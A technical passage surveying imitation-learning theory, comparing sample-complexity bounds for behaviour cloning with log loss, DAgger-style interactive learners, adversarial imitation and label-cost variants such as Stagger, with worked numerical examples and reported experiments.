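A learner that knows the dynamics still needs demonstrations. If every episode stays in its starting state, the dynamics don't help, and a learner that starts in a state absent from the demonstrations has to guess the rewarded action at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues use this example to derive a lower bound of |S|H/n, which is a factor of √H below the upper bound for MIMIC-MD. A year later, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues reported in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* that the H^(3/2) dependence had been shown to be optimal.

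Replay estimation, from Swamy and colleagues, extends the idea to problems too large for a table. It trains a clone on half the demonstrations and runs it many times in a simulator. A simulated episode is as good as a new demonstration as long as it stays in states where the clone has learned the expert's action. Once an episode leaves those states, the method relies on the other half of the demonstrations instead. It then matches the learner's frequencies to the combined estimate. In the two-state problem, 10,000 simulated runs would typically bring the 55% figure to within half a percentage point of 50%, so the learner would gain little by taking the wrong action.

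Training one policy by cloning and another by frequency matching, then keeping the better one, would not achieve the same rate. Swamy and colleagues show this with a coin toss that gives the learner either a problem hard for cloning or one hard for matching. With constant probability, both methods then do badly.

Outside the tabular setting, it is harder to tell where the clone can be trusted to match the expert. Swamy and colleagues give each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how far to trust the clone there, and multiply the weights along the episode. In their earlier 2021 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues had considered experts that follow a linear rule with d parameters, and had trusted the clone only where every rule consistent with the data gives the same action. For two actions and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the share of inputs that fail this test is about d^(3/2)/n. In a table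 with d states, the corresponding share is at most d/n. It is therefore harder to be certain of the expert's action with a linear rule than in a table of the same dimension, although the rule also lets the learner predict actions in unseen states.

### Adversarial imitation

A learner without a simulator can still try out actions in the real environment. Adversarial imitation methods use this interaction to train two components against each other. One is a reward function, trained to score the demonstrations higher than the learner's behaviour, and the other is a policy, trained to earn more of that reward. The best-known example is GAIL (Ho and Ermon, 2016). Unlike DAgger, these methods never query the expert.

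Algorithms that must learn the dynamics need practice episodes as well as demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares earlier results, including a 2023 algorithm called MB-TAIL for tabular problems with deterministic experts. If the user will accept an imitation gap of g, MB-TAIL needs on the order of H^(3/2)|S|/g demonstrations, the same rate as MIMIC-MD, and about H³|S|²|A|/g² practice episodes to learn the dynamics. For 10 states, two actions, H = 100, a gap of one point and constants of one, that means 10,000 demonstrations and 200 million episodes. Cloning would need 100,000 demonstrations and no practice.

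Li and colleagues' own algorithm, MB-AIL, does not require a table. In each round it runs the current policy for one episode and updates the reward function with a no-regret algorithm. It then finds all the models of the dynamics that fit the data reasonably well, and trains the next policy on the most favourable of them, which encourages it to explore. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, the number of demonstrations needed is of order

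σ² log(N_r)/g² + log(N_r)/g

where σ² is the variance of the expert's total reward and N_r is the number of candidate reward functions. The number of practice episodes also grows like 1/g².

For cloning, the corresponding quantity is the number of candidate policies. Adversarial imitation therefore needs fewer demonstrations if the user knows a lot about the reward. With one candidate reward function, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. Cloning does better if the expert follows a simple deterministic rule in an unpredictable environment. It then needs only log|Π|/g demonstrations, because it copies actions and does not have to estimate how often chance events occur.

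Li and colleagues describe MB-AIL as minimax-optimal in its use of practice episodes when demonstrations are scarce. Their lower bound includes a term that grows like 1/g², but that term is multiplied by e^(−n), which falls below one in a billion by the 21st demonstration. The optimality result therefore gives little information about learners with even a modest dataset.

In their experiments, each method had 64 demonstrations of a simulated robot:

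| Robot | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 |
| Walker | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 |

MB-AIL's advantage on the humanoid is very large, but the scores are averages of only three runs, and the neural-network version tested only approximates the algorithm in the theorem.

A learner must practise if the demonstrations do not include actions, as when it watches a video of someone driving. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, study this case for problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The numbers of expert samples and practice episodes their algorithm needs both grow like 1/g². They also prove that the number of episodes must grow at this rate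 even with unlimited expert data.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain a faster rate by adding two penalties, one on large rewards and one on policies that stray from a reference policy. After K practice episodes and n demonstrations, the error in the penalised objective is of order 1/K + 1/n, even for stochastic experts. Zhou and colleagues point out that this result does not carry over directly to the ordinary imitation gap, because the penalties introduce bias. Weakening the penalties could reduce that bias, but it would also loosen the bounds, which are inversely proportional to the penalties' strength. If the strength had to shrink in proportion to g, the requirement would return to 1/g².

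### Querying the expert when mistakes are recoverable

The 2020 lower bound implies that querying the expert doesn't help in the worst case, but DAgger often outperforms cloning in practice. In their 2021 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues attribute the difference to the bad state, from which even the expert cannot escape. They therefore consider only problems with recovery cost at most μ, for which Ross and colleagues had proved that a learner with error ε on its own states loses at most μHε. They still had to determine how small a learner can make ε in n episodes.

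For a deterministic expert, simple counting gives the answer. Let the learner query the expert in every state it visits, and from then on copy the answer whenever it is in that state at that step. Each combination of state and step can surprise it in only one episode, so it makes at most |S|H mistakes in all n episodes. That is an average error of at most |S|/n per step. If the learner picks one of its n policies at random and uses it for a whole episode, its expected error on its own states is also at most |S|/n. Rajaraman and colleagues reach the same rate with a no-regret algorithm. The expected gap is therefore at most of order

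μ|S|H/n

They also prove that no interactive learner can do better by more than a constant factor once n is at least |S|H.

Offline learners do not benefit in the same way. Rajaraman and colleagues add a single recovery action to the bad state, which would let the expert leave at once and allows μ to be as low as 1. The expert never visits the bad state, so the demonstrations never show which action this is. With 100 actions and 100 steps, a learner that guesses at random has more than a one-in-three chance of never finding it. The gap is still of order |S|H²/n, whereas an interactive learner can query the expert on its first visit. For 10 states, H = 100, μ = 1 and constants of one, the gap is 0.1 points for an interactive learner after 10,000 episodes and 10 points for an offline learner with 10,000 demonstrations.

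This separation requires at least as many actions as steps. With only two actions, a learner that chose between them with equal probability in the bad state would escape after two steps on average. The proof therefore does not apply to problems like the driving task.

The lower bounds also depend on the expert having a separate rule for every step, so that data from one step don't help at another. Rajaraman and colleagues show that if the expert instead follows one linear rule with d parameters throughout the episode, a learner can achieve a gap of order dH/n, up to a logarithmic factor, from demonstrations alone.

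## Maximum likelihood without a penalty for long horizons, 2024

Rajaraman and colleagues had proved the dH/n rate only for linear rules, with a specially designed training objective. In 2024 Foster and colleagues proved a bound linear in H for every finite policy class that contains a deterministic expert, using the log-loss cloning that most engineers already use. They let the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and a constant R, which separates the length of an episode from the amount of reward at stake. Dense rewards give R = H, while a single point for finishing on the road gives R = 1. With R = 1 and the same parameters at every step, their bound does not depend on the horizon.

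### A distance between whole trajectories

Because cloning with log loss is maximum likelihood over whole trajectories, its error is easiest to measure as a distance between two distributions over trajectories, P^π for a policy π and P^E for the expert. The squared Hellinger distance is

D²(π) = Σ_τ ( √P^π(τ) − √P^E(τ) )²

D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no trajectory is possible under both. Multiplying out the square gives D² = 2 − 2A, where A is the overlap Σ_τ √(P^π(τ) P^E(τ)).

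On the road without gusts, the careful driver always produces the same ten-step trajectory. A clone that turns in the centre with probability 0.01 produces it with probability 0.99^10, or 0.904. The overlap is √0.904 = 0.951, so D² is 0.098.

If the class contains the expert, the maximum-likelihood policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(π̂) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The proof resembles the counting argument for finite classes. For a candidate π and one demonstration τ, the square root of the likelihood ratio is √(P^π(τ)/P^E(τ)). Its average over the expert's trajectories is the overlap A = 1 − D²/2, which is at most e^(−D²/2). Because the demonstrations are independent, the product of these square roots over all n of them averages at most e^(−nD²/2). Maximum likelihood can choose π only if π makes the data at least as probable as the expert does, which means the product is at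 least 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches 1 with probability no greater than its average, so π is chosen with probability at most e^(−nD²/2). Summing over |Π| policies and setting the total equal to δ gives the bound.

The argument does not involve the horizon, because it treats each demonstration as a single sample. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses the same argument with the likelihood ratio instead of its square root. The ratio has an expected value of at most 1, so with high probability no policy in the class has an average log loss per trajectory that is lower than the expert's by more than log(2|Π|/δ)/n. A learner that keeps every policy within this margin of the lowest average loss will therefore keep the expert with high probability.

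### From trajectories to reward

Suppose the expert is deterministic. Let ρ be the probability that a clone driving for one episode takes at least one action that the expert would not have taken. Three steps connect ρ to the reward.

1. ρ is at most D². A deterministic expert can never produce a trajectory that contains a disagreement, so P^E is zero there and the trajectory contributes its full probability P^π̂(τ) to the sum that defines D². These contributions add up to ρ.
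2. ρ is the same whichever of the two is driving. Suppose the expert drives and the clone only names the action it would take. The probability that they agree throughout is, in both cases,

   Σ_τ P_0(s_1) · ∏_h P_h(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h) · ∏_h π̂_h(a_h | s_h) π^E_h(a_h | s_h)

   and exchanging the two policies leaves this unchanged.
3. The imitation gap is at most Rρ. In the two-car argument, the cars separate with probability ρ, and the clone can then lose at most R.

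Foster and colleagues consider the second step perhaps the most critical. The probability of at least one disagreement in an episode is the same whether the clone or the expert drives, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. Error rates per step lack this symmetry. Over 100 steps, the clone that turns in the centre with probability 0.001 and holds at the edge has a 9.5% probability of at least one disagreement in either case, but its error rate per step is 0.001 on the expert's states and 0.049 on its own.

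Together the steps give a gap of at most R·D². Foster and colleagues take a longer route through a related distance and state the result as 4R·D². Their final bound is

J(π^E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With a million policies, δ = 0.05, R = 1 and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound on the loss is about 0.014, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand. With dense rewards and H = 100, it is 1.4 points out of 100. For the eight deterministic policies of the driving task at the same horizon, about 4,600 demonstrations are enough to guarantee a loss of at most one point, whereas the older bound required 51,000.

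A fixed error rate per step still compounds. A clone that makes an error with probability 0.001 at each step departs from the expert in 10% of 100-step episodes and 63% of 1,000-step episodes. The likelihood bound limits the probability of any error in an episode, so for the same number of demonstrations, the error rate per step has to fall as the demonstrations get longer. This is plausible when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, because a longer demonstration gives more evidence about them.

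The conversion from distance to reward cannot be improved much. For any clone and any expert, Foster and colleagues construct a reward under which the clone loses at least R·D²/6. This reward may depend on the whole history of the episode.

### Why the older bound was too large

The quadratic bound came from two steps. The first bounds the error rate ε on the expert's states by about log(|Π|/δ)/n, and the second bounds the loss by H²ε. Foster and colleagues point out that each step is tight, but on different examples.

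The first step is tight when mistakes cluster. Suppose H = 100, there are 1,000 demonstrations, and one episode in 1,000 begins in an unusual state and stays there. The clone is wrong at all 100 steps of such an episode. The chance that no demonstration includes this state is 37%, so the clone could easily have learned nothing about it. Its error rate is 0.001, which makes H²ε 10 points. But 999 episodes in 1,000 contain no mistake, so the average loss is at most 0.1 points.

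The second step is tight, up to a constant, when mistakes fall in different episodes. The clone that turns in the centre with probability 0.001 and holds at the edge has the same error rate and loses 4.8 points. However, the 1,000 demonstrations are only 0.999^100,000, or about e^(−100), times as probable under this clone as under the expert, so maximum likelihood would never choose it over the expert. A clone whose mistakes are spread out like this would need an error rate about 100 times smaller to have a realistic chance of being chosen.

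In both examples, a clone that is consistent with the training data errs in roughly one episode out of n. The older analysis combined the error rate from the first example with the damage from the second.

Cloning with 0-1 loss has the same advantage if every policy in the class is deterministic and one of them is the expert. The lowest training loss is then zero, so the clone agrees with every demonstration at every step. The counting argument still works if a bad policy is defined as one that disagrees with the expert at least once in more than a fraction ε of trajectories, instead of on more than a fraction ε of steps. So ρ is at most log(|Π|/δ)/n, and the gap is at most R times that. About 510 demonstrations are enough for the driving task. As far as Foster and colleagues know, nobody had stated this result before.

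Training with the 0-1 loss is fragile, though. With 1,000 demonstrations of H = 100 steps, training might stop while the clone still disagrees with 0.1% of the recorded actions (ε = 0.001). Those disagreements could all fall in one demonstration, or there could be one in every tenth demonstration. The 0-1 loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the clone can lose reward of order RHε, which is 10 points for R = 100. Log loss behaves better because its sum over a trajectory is minus the logarithm of the probability that the clone reproduces the whole trajectory. If this sum is on average ε_opt above its minimum when training stops, the guarantee worsens only by order R·ε_opt.

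This comparison somewhat favours log loss, because ε is an error per step and ε_opt is an error per trajectory. If an optimiser leaves the log loss 0.001 too high at every step, the excess adds up to 0.1 over 100 steps and 1 over 1,000. The guarantee is independent of the horizon only if the optimisation error for a whole trajectory does not grow with its length.

### What parameter sharing contributes

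The rate can still depend on the horizon through log|Π|. Let c be the logarithm of the number of rules available at a single step. Then log|Π| is c if the policy uses one rule throughout, and Hc if it can choose a separate rule at each step. The table gives the resulting rates for deterministic experts, leaving out constants and δ. The numbers in brackets are for eight rules, H = 100 and n = 10,000, with R = 1 in the first row.

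| Rewards | Shared parameters | Separate parameters at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Rc/n (0.0002) | HRc/n (0.02) |
| Dense, R = H | Hc/n (0.02) | H²c/n (2.1) |

The 2020 lower bound for tabular problems applies to the setting in the bottom right entry, so it does not conflict with the linear rate for shared parameters. Most neural policies belong in the middle column.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) summarises the result as saying that the horizon matters only if rewards are dense or the policy class is non-stationary. The second condition is slightly too broad, because the effect of the class depends on how fast log|Π| grows with the number of steps. A language model is non-stationary in that its choice can depend on its position in the text, but it uses the same weights to produce every token.

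For infinite classes, small errors in approximating a policy add up over an episode, so the covering number has to use a precision that shrinks like 1/H. For policies whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a linear score with d parameters, this adds only a logarithm of H, and D² is of order d log(Hn/δ)/n. For classes whose covering numbers grow faster, the dependence on H can be polynomial, and Foster and colleagues leave the best possible rate open.

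They also analyse a log-loss version of DAgger, to compare the two methods on equal terms. For each step, it weights the available rules by the probability they gave to the expert's past answers, and acts on the weighted average. Its gap is at most of order

μ · Σ_h log(|Π_h| H/δ) / n

where Π_h is the set of rules available at step h. With separate parameters and the logarithm of H left out, this is μHc/n, which replaces the R in the bound for cloning with the recovery cost μ. With shared parameters it is still μHc/n, because the analysis adds up the errors of all H steps. Cloning has Rc/n, which is no larger under dense rewards unless μ is below 1. The known advantage of DAgger in its dependence on the horizon therefore disappears for the kind of policy that nearly everyone trains.

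All this assumes that the class contains the expert and that the records are accurate. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that if the expert is outside the class, log-loss cloning can be worse than the best policy in the class by a factor that grows with H, even with unlimited data. If noise corrupts the expert's actions, Sriraman and colleagues' bound for a corrected form of cloning grows exponentially with H.

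### Lower bounds for learners that can ask

A comparison of upper bounds cannot rule out a better interactive algorithm. Foster and colleagues therefore construct a problem with two states, one common and one rare. The car stays in the state where it starts, and an episode starts in the rare state with a probability of order 1/n. Two candidate experts act identically in the common state but differently in the rare one. In the rare state, the learner earns a point each time it takes the expert's action.

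A learner that has never started in the rare state cannot tell which expert it faces, even if it chooses the actions and queries the expert at every step. If the probability of starting there is 1/n, this happens 37% of the time, and the learner then guesses wrongly half the time. A wrong guess loses H points in one episode out of n, so the expected loss is about 0.18H/n. The recovery cost is only 1, the class has only two policies, and knowing the dynamics would not help. So no algorithm can improve on the rate H/n for every class with shared parameters, although interaction can help a great deal for particular classes.

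Foster and colleagues show that little changes if an interactive learner's episodes count only when it queries the expert, and it can run as many others as it likes. Their second construction has m equally likely starting states, and the expert departs from a default rule in at most one of them. The learner must query the expert in a number of episodes proportional to m, or it loses on the order of H/m. The class has m + 1 policies, so the bound for ordinary cloning is worse by only a logarithmic factor.

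### Experts who vary their actions

With a stochastic expert, the probability of disagreement is no longer useful. An expert who tosses a coin at every step almost always disagrees at some point with an exact copy. Foster and colleagues return to the Hellinger distance and combine it with a measure of how much the expert's own random choices affect its reward. Let V_h(s) be the expert's expected reward from step h onwards in state s, with Q_h(s, a) as in the definition of the recovery cost. The measure is

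σ² = Σ_h E^E [ (Q_h(s_h, a_h) − V_h(s_h))² ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constants, cloning with log loss then has a gap of at most

√( σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + R log(n) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

Suppose three experts each have H = 100 and can earn up to one point per step. The first is deterministic, so σ² = 0 and only the second term remains, which matches the earlier bound except for log n. The second tosses a fair coin at each step for that step's point, so σ² = 100 × 0.25 = 25. The third tosses one fair coin at the start to decide whether all 100 steps earn a point or none do. That toss moves the expected reward by 50 points in either direction, so σ² = 2,500. With 10,000 demonstrations and log(|Π|/δ) set to 1, the first term is 0 points for the first expert, 0.05 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

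To prove the bound, Foster and colleagues write the gap as the clone's average of

Δ = Σ_h [ V_h(s_h) − Q_h(s_h, a_h) ]

This is the telescoping sum behind the recovery bound. When the expert drives, Δ averages zero, because V_h is the average of Q_h over the expert's own choices, and its variance is σ². The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how far the average of any function f can move between two distributions P and P':

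| E_P f − E_P' f | ≤ √( 2D² · (E_P f² + E_P' f²) )

Applying this inequality to Δ would give the first term directly if the average of Δ² were also near σ² when the clone drives. But the clone might make Δ much larger, and bounding each of its H terms by its maximum would make the result depend on the horizon again. Foster and colleagues show that under the expert, the running total of Δ rarely leaves a band whose width is R times a logarithm, whatever the horizon. They then analyse a hypothetical driver who follows the clone until the total leaves the band, then follows the expert. Inside the band, Δ is small enough for the inequality. The clone is unlikely to leave the band because its trajectories are close in distribution to the expert's, and the loss from leaving is at most R.

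σ² is never larger than the variance of the expert's total reward, which is at most R². With sparse rewards and shared parameters, the bound is therefore still independent of the horizon, though it falls like 1/√n instead of 1/n. With dense rewards it becomes H√(log(|Π|/δ)/n), and H² returns. For a million policies, H = 100, δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of one point, the bound calls for about 168,000 demonstrations from a stochastic expert and 1,700 from a deterministic one, with all constants set to one.

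A lower bound shows that this is unavoidable. Divide the episode into blocks of K steps. At the start of each block the expert chooses one of two actions with probabilities ½ + b and ½ − b, and the choice fixes the reward for the whole block. The learner knows b but not which action the expert prefers or which action earns more reward. In n episodes it sees nH/K choices, so it cannot reliably detect a preference smaller than about √(K/(nH)). An error of that size produces a loss H times as large, or √(HK/n). In this problem σ² is at most HK, so the loss matches √(σ²/n), and setting K = H gives the H² requirement. Querying the expert does not help, because the choice comes up equally often whatever the learner does.

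The loss occurs with a probability of at least one in eight. This means no learner can achieve with high probability the 1/n rate that Rajaraman and colleagues proved on average for stochastic experts in tabular problems. Foster and colleagues doubt that even the average rate extends beyond tabular problems.

Dense rewards require fewer demonstrations if no single action matters much. If one action changes the expert's expected remaining reward by at most μ̃ in either direction, σ² is at most μ̃²H and the first term is of order μ̃√(H log(|Π|/δ)/n). The required number of demonstrations is then linear in H again. Unlike the recoverability parameter μ, μ̃ also bounds the gain from actions better than the expert's.

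The stochastic case applies to language models, since the people who wrote the training text could have continued it in many ways. If a task awards one point for a correct answer, R = 1 and the bound does not explicitly depend on the length of the text. Foster and colleagues expect that errors accumulate over long texts because limits of the architecture, the data or the optimiser make a small Hellinger distance hard to reach, rather than because of a fundamental limit of next-token prediction, as some researchers had suggested. Their theorem supports this only in part. It rules out an extra penalty for length once the distance is small, but it does not show that the distance stays small as texts get longer.

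### Four experiments

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained clones with log loss on four tasks at different horizons. The expert was always a neural network. The clone started from random weights and had the same architecture as the expert, so that the policy class could represent the expert. They scaled rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1, which puts every task in the sparse setting.

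| Task | What the policy does | Effect of a longer horizon on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Moves the joints of a simulated walking figure | Little or none |
| BeamRider | Plays an Atari game from screen images | Slight decrease |
| Car | Steers between lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal | Slight increase |
| Dyck | Closes open brackets in the correct order | Clear increase |

In Walker2d and BeamRider, the horizon ranged from 50 to 500. Neither task changes as the horizon grows, and the same stationary policy works at every horizon. Foster and colleagues suggest that the BeamRider clones improved because longer episodes contain more state-action pairs. The improvement is consistent with the theory, which gives an upper bound for all problems but a lower bound only for specially constructed ones.

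BeamRider is the better test of the theorem because it has nine discrete actions. Walker2d's actions are continuous, and the experimenters made the expert deterministic by always playing the mean of its action distribution. The clone outputs a Gaussian distribution, which gives any exact action a probability of zero, so its Hellinger distance from such an expert is always 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that neither 0-1 loss nor log loss is adequate for imitating a deterministic expert with continuous actions and deterministic transitions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in such problems can compound exponentially however easy the training loss is to minimise. Walker2d's flat results therefore show that this particular task tolerates imitation errors.

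The other two tasks get harder as they get longer. In Dyck, a small transformer receives a string of brackets that needs exactly H more symbols to complete it, and earns a point if the finished string is valid. For longer completions, the model must track more open brackets. In Car, the goal is H steps away, and the agent can no longer earn any reward after a collision. Foster and colleagues argue that the policy class must grow with H to contain the expert, so the Hellinger distance grows too and the theory does not predict a constant gap.

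As evidence, they multiplied together the norms of the expert network's weight matrices and took the logarithm, a rough measure of how complex a function the network computes. It rose substantially with H for Dyck and only a little for Car, in line with the growth of the gap. This fits their explanation, but they compared only two tasks, and the measure is only a proxy. Any quantity that grew faster with H for Dyck than for Car would have fitted equally well.

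They also compared log loss with squared error. The two performed about equally on Walker2d and Car, but training with squared error failed on BeamRider, possibly for numerical reasons. During one training run on Walker2d with squared error, some policies had nearly the same validation loss but very different rewards. An estimate of the Hellinger distance still tracked the reward closely, which suggests it would be useful for choosing among saved policies.

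None of the experiments included an interactive learner, so they do not test the claim that DAgger has no advantage in its dependence on the horizon. Many earlier experiments favoured DAgger, but Foster and colleagues note that these typically did not separate the benefit of interaction from the effect of the loss function.

### How complexity grows with the length of demonstrations

A language model that operates a computer through typed commands is a practical case of long demonstrations with shared parameters. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's command-line sessions. They used the same 59,407 sessions in each training run, varied the cutoff from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and gave each trained model eight attempts at every benchmark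 task.

| Tokens kept per session | Training time (hours) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 10 | 78 | 24 |
| 8K | 22 | 97 | 25 |
| 12K | 35 | 111 | 29 |
| 16K | 51 | 110 | 26 |

Dang and colleagues explain the levelling-off with a refinement of log|Π|. They treat two policies as the same if they act identically in every history that the teacher can reach within its first H decisions, and define C(H) as the logarithm of the number of policies that remain distinct. Increasing H can separate policies but never merge them, so C(H) cannot fall. On the gusty road, only the centre is reachable at the first decision, so the eight stationary policies reduce to two and C(1) = log 2. The edge is also reachable from the second decision on, so C rises to log 4 and stays there, because the careful driver never enters the ditch.

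Let M be the largest possible loss for one action. Their bound on the excess imitation loss over the full session, for a model trained on the first H decisions, is

B(H) + √2 · ΓM · √( (C(H) + log(2/δ)) / n )

B(H) is the most that can go wrong because the model never saw the later decisions. They assume it shrinks as H grows. Γ measures how much an error in the early part can grow over the rest of the session. The two terms change in opposite directions as H changes, so an intermediate cutoff may give the best guarantee.

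This is compatible with the horizon-free result. Longer demonstrations can only bring C(H) closer to log|Π|, its upper limit, which the likelihood bound already uses. The growth of C(H) with length does suggest one reason why log|Π| may be pessimistic for short episodes, and why tasks like Dyck look harder as they get longer.

The bound is much weaker as an explanation of the table. It applies to loss on the teacher's own histories, not to task success, and Dang and colleagues say it does not imply that the true error rises beyond some cutoff. Γ can be arbitrarily large. The difference in successful attempts between 12K and 16K is within the two to three attempts by which repeated evaluations varied, and only the number of tasks solved clearly fell.

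One of their control experiments also points to a different cause, optimisation. Training first on sessions cut at 8K and then continuing at 16K raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 123, even without selecting the later data. Choosing the continuations to which the 8K model assigned the highest probability raised it only slightly more, to 126 at best. If changing the schedule recovers most of the lost performance, optimisation probably accounts for much of the plateau, although the two-stage models also trained for more passes over the data.

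## When querying the expert still helps, 2024–2025

Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive algorithm improves on log-loss cloning for every realizable policy class, but an algorithm can still do much better on particular classes. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that the result does not address how training proceeds or rule out gains from the structure of a particular problem. The result also does not cover experts outside the policy class. Foster and colleagues count expert data in whole trajectories, and the comparison changes if each label is counted separately.

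### Correcting a mistake instead of avoiding it

Foster and colleagues give three examples in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the horizon. One has only two steps and resembles a choice of roads. A driver picks one of 1,000 roads. Half lead to an open gate, where any action earns a point. The others lead to a locked gate with two buttons, only one of which opens it and earns the point. The expert picks at random among the 500 roads to the open gate, so it never reaches the locked one, though it knows which button to press.

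DAgger does not need to learn which road to take. A learner that picks roads at random reaches the locked gate half the time, so in five episodes it has a 97% chance of reaching the gate at least once and asking the expert which button is right. After that, it earns the point whichever road it takes.

A clone can't learn which button to press from the demonstrations, so it has to learn which roads to avoid. The class contains a policy for every combination of 500 road choices and one button choice, and log|Π| is about 690. If the clone picks at random among the policies that best fit 500 demonstrations, it still takes a bad road 27% of the time and presses the wrong button in half of those cases, losing 0.13 points on average. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations must grow in proportion to the number of roads.

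However, their proof covers only proper learners, which must return a policy from the class. An improper learner, which has no such restriction, could match the expert after a single trajectory by always taking the road shown in the first demonstration. Foster and colleagues expect the result to extend to improper learners, but only with a more complicated construction.

### Feedback on every action

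AggreVaTe improves on DAgger if the locked gate has 1,000 buttons, 500 of which open it, and the expert presses one of those 500 at random. A DAgger query at the gate reveals one working button. A proper learner must imitate the expert's whole distribution over buttons, and the number of queries this takes again grows in proportion to the number of buttons.

With value-based feedback, the learner sees the advantage of every button, meaning how much worse it is than the expert's choice, so a single visit to the gate identifies all 500 working buttons. (This is more information than the 2014 version of AggreVaTe provides, since it tries one action per episode.) The same feedback would be useless on recorded demonstrations, because they never reach the locked gate, and the roads all have equal advantages since the expert earns the point whichever one it starts on.

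According to Foster and colleagues, earlier guarantees showed only that AggreVaTe was no worse than DAgger, and did not identify problems where value feedback helps. They only sketch the proof for their own example of such a problem. This result too depends on the restriction to proper learners, because an improper version of DAgger could keep pressing the one button it had learned.

### A state the expert never visits

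DAgger does not search for informative states. To show how this can be a drawback, Foster and colleagues extend the two-state problem from their lower bound, in which two candidate experts differ only in a rare starting state. They add a third state where the candidates also differ, and an action that leads there from the common state but that neither candidate ever takes.

A learner that deliberately takes the action can query the expert in the new state and immediately find out which candidate it faces. If the rare state has probability 1/1,000, one episode is enough 99.9% of the time. DAgger runs only policies from the class or mixtures of them, none of which takes the action, so its loss is of order H/n, like cloning's. For H = 100 and n = 1,000, a learner that has never started in the rare state has to guess between the candidates and loses about 0.05 points on average. This is small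 in absolute terms but about half of the 0.1 points the expert earns.

Foster and colleagues call both this example and the first "somewhat contrived". They present the examples as starting points for a theory that depends on the policy class, and for algorithms that deliberately seek information.

### Paying for each label

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, find a more general advantage by changing what counts as cost. They charge one unit for each state-action pair in a recorded demonstration, so a demonstration costs H, and C units for each query, where C is at least 1. Their algorithm, Stagger (State-wise DAgger), asks for one label per episode:

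1. Run the current policy for an episode.
2. Pick one of the H visited states at random and ask the expert for an action there.
3. Update the policy with the log loss on this label.
4. After N queries, pick one of the N policies at random at the start of each episode and use it throughout.

The update is simple if every policy in the class is deterministic. The learner drops each policy that contradicts a label, and at every step it acts on a random draw from those that remain. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ

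J(π^E) − J(π̂) ≤ μH · (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)) / N

At each query, some fraction of the remaining policies agrees with the expert's label, and the learner's log loss on that label is minus the logarithm of this fraction. The product of these fractions is the share of the class that remains after all the queries, which is at least 1/|Π| because the expert is never eliminated. The total log loss is therefore at most log|Π|, however many queries the learner makes. A concentration argument then shows that the error rates of the N policies on their own states add up to at most log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ). Dividing by N bounds the average error rate, which the recovery bound multiplies by μH.

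N queries cost as much as CN/H demonstrations. With that many demonstrations, cloning's bound is of order RH log|Π|/(CN), so Stagger has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ. The table shows how many labels guarantee a loss of at most one point on the driving task, with eight policies, H = 100 and δ = 0.05. For cloning, it uses the sharper 0-1 bound, which requires about 510 demonstrations.

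| Road | Recovery cost μ | Queries for Stagger | Recorded actions for cloning | C at which costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With kerb | 1 | 807 | 51,000 | 63 |
| With ditch | 98 | 79,000 | 51,000 | 0.6 |

On the kerbed road, Stagger is cheaper even if a query costs 60 times as much as a recorded action. On the road with the ditch, it has no advantage at any permitted cost ratio C. Sparse rewards also leave less room for improvement, because if an episode is worth one point, R/μ is large only when a single wrong action barely lowers the chance of success.

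These are upper bounds, but Foster and colleagues' two-state problem shows that the difference can be real. A learner that collects labels for whole trajectories needs on the order of H/g trajectories, or H²/g labels, to reach a gap of g. Li and Zhang note that Stagger needs only about H/g labels. However, the car in that problem never leaves its starting state, so each demonstration repeats the same information H times. An offline learner that could obtain just one label per demonstration would save as many labels as Stagger does. The saving in this example therefore comes from avoiding redundant labels, not from interaction. Li and Zhang leave open how few labels are enough in general.

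They also analyse Tragger, a version of DAgger that buys labels for whole trajectories. It picks one policy at the start of each episode and treats the episode's labels as a single sample. Its gap after N episodes is at most

2R · (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)) / N

This bound has the same order as the one for cloning and does not require mistakes to be recoverable. The weaker guarantee that Foster and colleagues gave for log-loss DAgger with shared parameters was therefore specific to their version of the algorithm.

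Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated robots, with episodes of 1,000 steps and ten runs per method. When queries and recorded actions counted equally, Stagger matched or outperformed cloning with half as many labels. The gains were larger on the harder tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker, than on Ant and Hopper.

Tragger did much worse than Stagger on Ant and HalfCheetah, and was often worse than behaviour cloning. Its early policies performed badly, but it still requested expert labels until the end of each episode. On Hopper and Walker, an episode ends when the robot falls, which limits the number of wasted labels, and Tragger's performance was closer to Stagger's.

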